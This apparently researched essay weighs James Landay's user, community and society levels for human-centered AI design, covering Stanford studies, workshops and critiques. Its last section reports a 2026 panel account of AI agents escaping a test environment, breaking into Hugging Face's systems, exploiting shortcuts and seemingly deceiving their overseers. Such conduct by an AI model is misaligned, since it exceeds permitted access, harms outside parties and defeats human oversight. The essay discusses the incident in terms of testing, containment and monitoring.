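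The results for belonging show why it matters to test people in a real setting. In the online survey, people who saw pictures of workplaces reported a greater sense of belonging when the rooms had windows or natural materials. In a later virtual-reality experiment with 237 people, Altaf, Tavakoli and colleagues, again including Landay, found that windows increased belonging (*Impact of windows, natural materials, and diverse representations in built environments*). In the real offices, neither feature made a significant difference. Douglas and colleagues suspect that the online participants paid more attention to the rooms because the survey asked them to imagine working there. The participants in the real offices also spent only about half an hour there.

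The office experiment tested rooms, not an AI system. AI comes in at the next stage Landay describes, which would combine data from the building, personal devices and people's own reports to measure outcomes such as stress and productivity. In his slides, Landay says that all studies are opt-in and emphasizes data security and discussions with stakeholders. He then adds that this is "only user-centered."

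Douglas and colleagues found that 88 percent of participants did not want their employer to monitor them at work, although they generally trusted Stanford. Most also worried about a computer that could sense their emotional state.

Landay counts a building's residents and managers as its users. At the community level, he adds visitors, delivery people, the food vendors who work outside, and people with an invisible disability or marginalized identity that they don't want to disclose. At the society level, he asks who gets access to "these fancy buildings" at all. The community level matters because a delivery driver may walk past the sensors without having agreed to anything. But Landay reports no study with drivers or vendors and no research on who gets access, so the project named the community and society levels but reached only the user level.

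### The implication-design workshop

A smart building also needs a way to tell visitors what it is sensing. In his slides, Landay follows this problem with implication design, which means building a product's ethical implications into the product itself. One example is Eyecam, a webcam shaped like a human eye that blinks and looks around to remind people that they are being watched. Another is Alias, a device that sits on a smart speaker and interrupts its microphones until the owner wants to use it.

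Nava Haghighi, Matthew Jörke and their colleagues at Stanford turned the idea into a workshop in 2023, for people with no training in design. It originally took six hours and had three rounds:

1. **Anticipation.** Participants choose a use for a new technology, think of its good and bad consequences, and put them on cards.
2. **Implication design.** They use craft materials to make changes that deal with the bad consequences.
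3. **Action.** In a role-playing game, a player draws one good and one bad consequence. The group decides which of the people affected would care more about each one, and then everyone designs a change that keeps the benefit and exposes or limits the harm.

The format suits Landay's community level because people propose designs themselves, before a product exists. Whether a workshop reaches that level depends on whom the organizers invite.

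### The workshop with older adults

Landay's group adapted the workshop for a senior center in San Francisco's Tenderloin, a neighborhood with high rates of poverty. *They Make Us Old Before We're Old* (Estrada et al., 2024) describes how the group spent four months planning the workshop with the center. They enlarged the print, split the six hours into four 90-minute sessions, and gave a blind artist a personal assistant. Thirteen people with an average age of 70 took part, and ten of them came to every session. The participants made more than 50 prototypes.

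They warmed up with Toilet Buddy, an imaginary smart toilet that analyzes its users' waste and gives health advice. One man said he would "take a hammer and destroy it all," and others worried that it would reveal their diet or drug use to the rest of the center. Later, some participants found uses for it. One wanted it to tell him privately whether he needed a colonoscopy.

The main sessions were about a talking device that a doctor has programmed to ask about a patient's health and report the answers. Landay quotes some of the proposals in his slides. One person wanted different levels of access for the doctor, a nurse, the building's security staff, family and friends. Another wanted colored buttons, with a red one to "stop everything." Participants also weighed the risk of leaking information about drug use against the benefit of their doctors knowing about it.

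One man had a more fundamental objection than privacy. He feared that his family would come to rely on the technology to care for him instead of doing it themselves. A user test of a finished device could easily miss that concern, because the device might work perfectly and still have this effect.

This project involved the people affected more directly than the others did. The researchers still made the main decision, whether to build the device, and asked participants only to modify it. The workshop had only 13 people, all from one senior center, so it can reveal problems but can't show how common they are.

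The participants were also the device's intended users, so the workshop belongs mainly to the user level. One proposal was a doorway detector that would check how much money caregivers were carrying and stop anyone who tried to leave with more than they had brought. An older person who has been robbed might welcome it, but an honest caregiver would have to accept a search after every shift. The workshop asked participants to consider other people's interests, but no caregivers were there to speak for themselves.

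Landay's slides describe technology that would help older people stay in their homes and improve the skills of their health aides, which he presents as a response to a growing shortage of care workers. That would make the aides users too, and it connects the project to a society-level problem. The workshop did not test whether the device would ease the shortage.

### The exercise coach

Ziems and colleagues use GPTCoach, an exercise-coaching chatbot from Landay's group, as a case study of how to apply HCI methods to a language model.

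This was user-level work. According to the survey, domain experts contributed through interviews and by judging the chatbot's conversations. At the 2022 conference, Landay had called for deeper involvement, saying that experts should be "true partners on a project from the start." The reported evaluation covered only the conversation between the chatbot and its user. A community-level study might examine how a user's family is affected when the user starts training every evening. A society-level study might examine whether a cheap coach gets inactive people to exercise or mostly attracts people who already do.

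## Objections to the framework's practicality

No one appears to have published a critique of the three levels themselves. The closest thing to criticism of Landay himself is a 2019 essay responding to a post he wrote for HAI's launch. The other objections concern the methods and aims he relies on, such as participatory design and "AI for Good". Some come from writing about the field in general, and others follow from the framework itself.

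### Criticism of Landay himself: the 2019 launch post

Landay opened his post with an office that detects when a worker slouches, tires or changes mood, and adjusts itself to keep that person alert. He called this a glimpse of AI's true potential. A doctoral student in the same HCI group at Stanford replied that the office would look different to someone with less control over their job. An employer could tune the lights to get more work out of people and send them home exhausted, or have software judge their personality from their eye movements. The student thought Landay's vision came easily to someone who had never worked under close surveillance, as many drivers and domestic workers do.

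The student also objected to Landay's history of computing. The post celebrated Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of the mouse, hyperlinks and video conferencing, but didn't mention that the Defense Department funded the institute where he worked. The student thought computer scientists were repeating a mistake of twentieth-century anthropologists, who studied communities for governments and took decades to acknowledge the harm they had helped cause.

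The student's broadest charge in the essay was that HAI is an AI-centered institute because it starts with AI, whereas human-centered design starts with people and looks for whatever solution suits them. The student wanted HAI to reconsider leaders with a stake in AI's spread and to return money from organizations that depend on that spread.

Landay's later scheme answers part of this. His questions about smart buildings now cover visitors and vendors, and his own team found that most participants did not want an employer to monitor them. But the three levels sort people by how close they are to a system, while the student's complaint was about power. The worker in the sensing office and the manager who reads the data are both users. A team could interview both and still build what the manager wants, because the manager's company is paying.

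The criticism about starting with AI is also weaker now. Landay asks whether a city would do better with public transit than with self-driving cars, so his framework at least allows the answer that AI is the wrong tool. But a team with a budget to build AI will rarely give that answer. The complaints about HAI's money and leadership still stand, because the three levels are a method for designing products and don't address who runs or funds an institute. HAI's review of grant proposals doesn't resolve these complaints either, because the reviewers are Stanford faculty rather than people the research might affect.

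### Criticism of the methods: the community has no clear edge

A designer who wants to consult "the community" has to decide whom to include. Ziems and colleagues, who include Landay, concede that listing every indirect stakeholder can seem intractable and that no formula exists for choosing among them. Even the users of a general-purpose chatbot are hard to list, since they include students doing homework, professionals writing reports and people looking for help with their mental health.

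Defenders of the framework reply that designers don't need a complete list of stakeholders, but should find the most consequential ones early and keep them involved throughout. This is sensible, and other fields work in much the same way. Planners assessing the environmental effects of a dam, for example, can find out whose land will flood without interviewing everyone downstream.

The team has to judge which stakeholders are most consequential before it has consulted anyone. People it overlooks can't correct the mistake, because nobody has told them about the project. A team could reduce this risk by publishing its list of stakeholders and letting others argue that they belong on it, as environmental planners often do. Companies that keep their products secret until launch will find that difficult, and Landay doesn't say how they should handle it.

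### Nothing settles conflicts between the levels

Landay tells designers to study the needs of users, the community and society, but he gives no rule for choosing among them when they conflict. The passengers of a self-driving car may want a fast trip, while pedestrians want the car to slow down whenever someone nears the curb, and the city wants fewer cars. And if the analysis favors a train line over cars, a carmaker can't decide to build one instead.

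Ziems and colleagues note that broad themes such as transparency, privacy, safety and justice recur, but that people differ a great deal over how to put them into practice. Designers will get different answers about what is harmful or beneficial depending partly on whom they ask. Governments can write the dominant view into law, but general rules may miss the details of real use and fall behind the technology.

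The best reply is that these conflicts exist with or without Landay's scheme. Pedestrians and passengers already want different things, and a team that learns this early can still change the car. It is also not obvious that a fixed ranking would help. Always putting society first would let a city justify almost any burden on a small group, while always putting users first would leave little reason to consult anyone else.

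When a design method has no rule for resolving conflicts between groups, the people with the most influence over the team, usually its customers and investors, tend to win. A company could at least record which group's wishes it overrode and why. For choices beyond its control, it can give its forecasts and trip data to the city, which can limit the number of cars or spend more on buses. Governments and funders can choose between cars and trains, so Landay's society level may suit them better than the product teams he mostly addresses.

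### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a difficulty with any attempt to forecast social effects. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s that thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners asked about effects on society but did not foresee traffic jams, suburbs or air pollution.

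Landay wants designers to ask what will go wrong if their product succeeds. General-purpose models are a problem for this approach because the question is much harder to answer for them than for a car. A carmaker knows that its product will carry people along roads, but the developer of a language model doesn't know whether a given customer will use it to write contracts, tutor children or keep a lonely person company, and each use has its own effects.

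Software is easier to change than roads, which helps a little. A developer can update a model for all its users overnight. But people come to depend on software too. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested, and the company brought it back for paying subscribers within days.

Collingridge still thought people should try to control technology, and he advised them to choose options that leave room for correction, so that they can find mistakes quickly and fix them without great expense. Landay's framework is compatible with this, since he wants forecasting to continue throughout a project. A robotaxi company that starts in one city, reports its mileage and agrees in advance on what would make it stop can learn from a poor forecast before its cars are widespread. For effects on jobs, Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Experts Predict What Will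 Happen in 2026* mentions real-time dashboards that would track how many workers AI displaces. This kind of monitoring makes forecasting easier, because the forecaster only has to say what to watch for. It works less well for slow changes such as commuters moving farther from work, because people have already bought the houses by the time the change appears in the figures.

### Participation can be costly, token or extractive

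Landay's community level depends on participatory design, which takes time. His group needed four months just to plan its workshop at the San Francisco senior center. A university research project can take that long, but a company that releases a new version every few weeks would have to run its workshops on a separate schedule or consult the community much less thoroughly.

Cheaper participation is often token. In a 2023 study of participatory AI, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed recent projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people on fairly narrow questions and seldom let them decide what to build or whether to build it. The senior-center workshop fits this pattern because the older adults could redesign the device but not reject it.

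Participation can also be extractive, with a company taking people's knowledge and giving them little in return. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, by Mona Sloane and colleagues, warned of "participation-washing." It pointed out that machine learning already relies on the participation of huge numbers of people who label or generate data, often for little or no pay and without any say in the result. Calling them participants would make the process sound fairer without changing it.

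The scale of general-purpose models also makes it harder for communities to influence their design. In a 2024 paper, *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Harini Suresh and colleagues examined attempts to involve the public in building foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many different tasks. They concluded that affected communities can't meaningfully shape a model that is supposed to work for everyone everywhere. A nurse, for example, can contribute much more to the design of hospital software than to the training of a model that will also write advertisements and computer code.

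Developers have tried to get around this with large surveys. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge chatbot answers, then changed parts of the document that sets out how its models should behave. These exercises affected the models, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt, and a thousand people can't represent every community a chatbot reaches.

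Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to where people use the model. Hospitals, newsrooms or banks could develop shared rules and tools for their own field, and the people affected by a particular application could then help shape it. This is probably the best defense of Landay's community level, because his method works much better for a discharge-instructions tool in one hospital than for the underlying model. But it also limits what he can claim, because if the model has a fault, the hospital's patients and nurses can work around it or refuse to use the model, but they usually can't fix it.

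### Companies are rewarded for releasing fast

Landay's process adds work before release that competitors may skip, and including a sociologist on the product team doesn't remove the pressure to move quickly. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?*, speakers at a September 2026 HAI panel said economic and geopolitical conditions make it difficult to slow AI down, with AI developers racing one another and the United States racing China.

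Landay argues that part of the work makes business sense because faults cost less to fix early. This is persuasive at the user level, because a company loses customers if they can't use its product. It is weaker at the community level and weakest at the society level, where most of the harm falls on other people. For example, a robotaxi company loses fares if its display confuses riders, but bus passengers bear the delays if its cars slow down the city's buses.

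Landay's answer includes law and liability as well as better design. If an injured pedestrian can sue, the company has a financial reason to talk to pedestrians before launch. Liability works best when a victim can name the harm, the product and the company responsible. It does much less about congestion or a gradual loss of jobs, where thousands of people each lose a little and no one can prove which product caused it. Governments would need other tools for those harms, such as road charges, limits on fleet size or a requirement to publish data. So the legal answer also works better for the community than for society, and Landay has no separate proposal for harms to society.

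### Birhane's case against "AI for Good"

Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, wants to drop the label "AI for good", which Landay is trying to improve on. Her interview for the AI Now Institute, *AI for Good* (Birhane, 2026), doesn't discuss Landay.

Birhane argues that ending hunger or violence against women takes political will, negotiation and changes to existing institutions, which no technology can supply. Because developers build AI tools from data that reflects existing inequality, she says, using them for social good is like "building a palace with rotting wood." She accuses large technology firms of promoting their good works while they worsen inequality, supply wars and damage the environment, and she thinks the "social good" label helps them deflect criticism. She worries in particular about African governments that accept the promise that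 AI will let the continent "leapfrog" into prosperity.

Landay would agree with some of this, since he too says experts often apply AI to the wrong problem. But he still wants to make AI systems good, and thinks a wider design process gives them a better chance. Birhane doubts that any way of building AI can solve a problem that is basically political. She is clearly right that software won't be enough to solve hunger or gender violence, though a well-designed tool might still help an aid agency deliver food. Her argument is weaker for something like a hospital translation tool, where the problem is partly technical.

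She favors "abandoning the term entirely" and supporting small community projects that help people learn or communicate and whose organizers rarely call them AI for good. Funding these projects might change what people build, though dropping the label alone would not. She also wants governments to demand sound evidence of AI's benefits, not just lists of its risks, before adopting it.

Her demand for evidence is the strongest of these objections, and HAI's own researchers have made similar demands. In its predictions for 2026, Stanford HAI writes that the question is no longer whether AI can do something but "How well, at what cost, and for whom?" In the HAI policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues give policymakers three questions to ask: what exactly is the claim, what was tested, and do the two match? Their example is GPQA, a benchmark of difficult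 science questions. A high score shows a model can answer such questions, but people often cite it as proof of a general ability to reason.

Landay claims that designing at all three levels gives a system a better chance of doing good, but neither his group's studies nor the survey about HAI's ethics review compared a system designed this way with a similar one designed only for its users. Birhane's preferred alternative has the same problem. She says she knows of many small projects that do excellent work, but she gives no results for them.

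### What Landay concedes

Landay admits that the work is hard and that the methods are at an early stage. He suggests starting with the community level, so he doesn't expect a team to do everything at once.

These concessions answer the complaint about cost fairly well, since a team with little money can begin with a few of the people around its users. They don't help with conflicts between groups or with the pressure to release. Collingridge's dilemma also shows a drawback of starting with the community, because a team that leaves society for later postpones work on the effects that are hardest to reverse. Landay described the field in much the same way in 2022 and 2025, so the talks in between had not produced a method he considered mature.

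### AI agents that act against instructions

The September 2026 panel also discussed a danger that Landay's levels don't obviously cover. AI agents built by OpenAI, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diyi Yang, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote the 2026 survey with Landay, said researchers already knew that models exploit shortcuts to meet a goal, but the scale was new to her, with hundreds of agents working together over a long period. Surya Ganguli, a Stanford physicist, said the science of interacting models was only beginning. Rob Reich, a political scientist at HAI, was most worried by what looked like deliberate deception, and concluded that "we have genuine cause for concern."

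Landay's scheme would help somewhat here. Hugging Face was an indirect stakeholder in someone else's experiment. A team that had asked who might suffer if the test went wrong might have thought of outside companies, and could then have agreed on whom to warn and how to shut the test down. But the levels start from a system's users, and these agents were still in testing. Interviews and workshops also can't reveal whether a group of agents will deceive the people watching it. That problem requires technical work on testing, containment and monitoring. Shneiderman's demand for visible controls and activity logs addresses it more directly, although logs only help if someone can interpret them in time.

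Landay was not on the panel, but he gave the San Francisco Examiner an interview that month, which Stanford HAI lists under the headline "Stanford AI Expert Calls For More Transparency, Less Doomerism". According to HAI's summary, he responded to the latest round of "doomerism", a dismissive word for predictions of an AI catastrophe, and discussed what policymakers should do about it. An undated Stanford HAI article has a similar headline, *Real AI Threats Are Disinformation, Bias, And Lack Of Transparency*. Editors usually write headlines, so neither is a precise statement of his views, but both suggest that he gives more weight to harms people already experience than to a loss of control over AI.

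Landay and the panel seem to agree on transparency. The speakers' proposals included independent testing, public oversight and more openness from developers. Current law may not secure that openness. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that US state laws may be poorly equipped for events like the Hugging Face break-in, and that the European Union's duty to report them also has important limits. It cites two more cases from 2026 to illustrate the risk that incidents go unreported, one involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and the other an Australian government health portal. The people who rely on that portal are the kind of community Landay has in mind, and they can't take part in decisions about an incident if nobody tells them about it.
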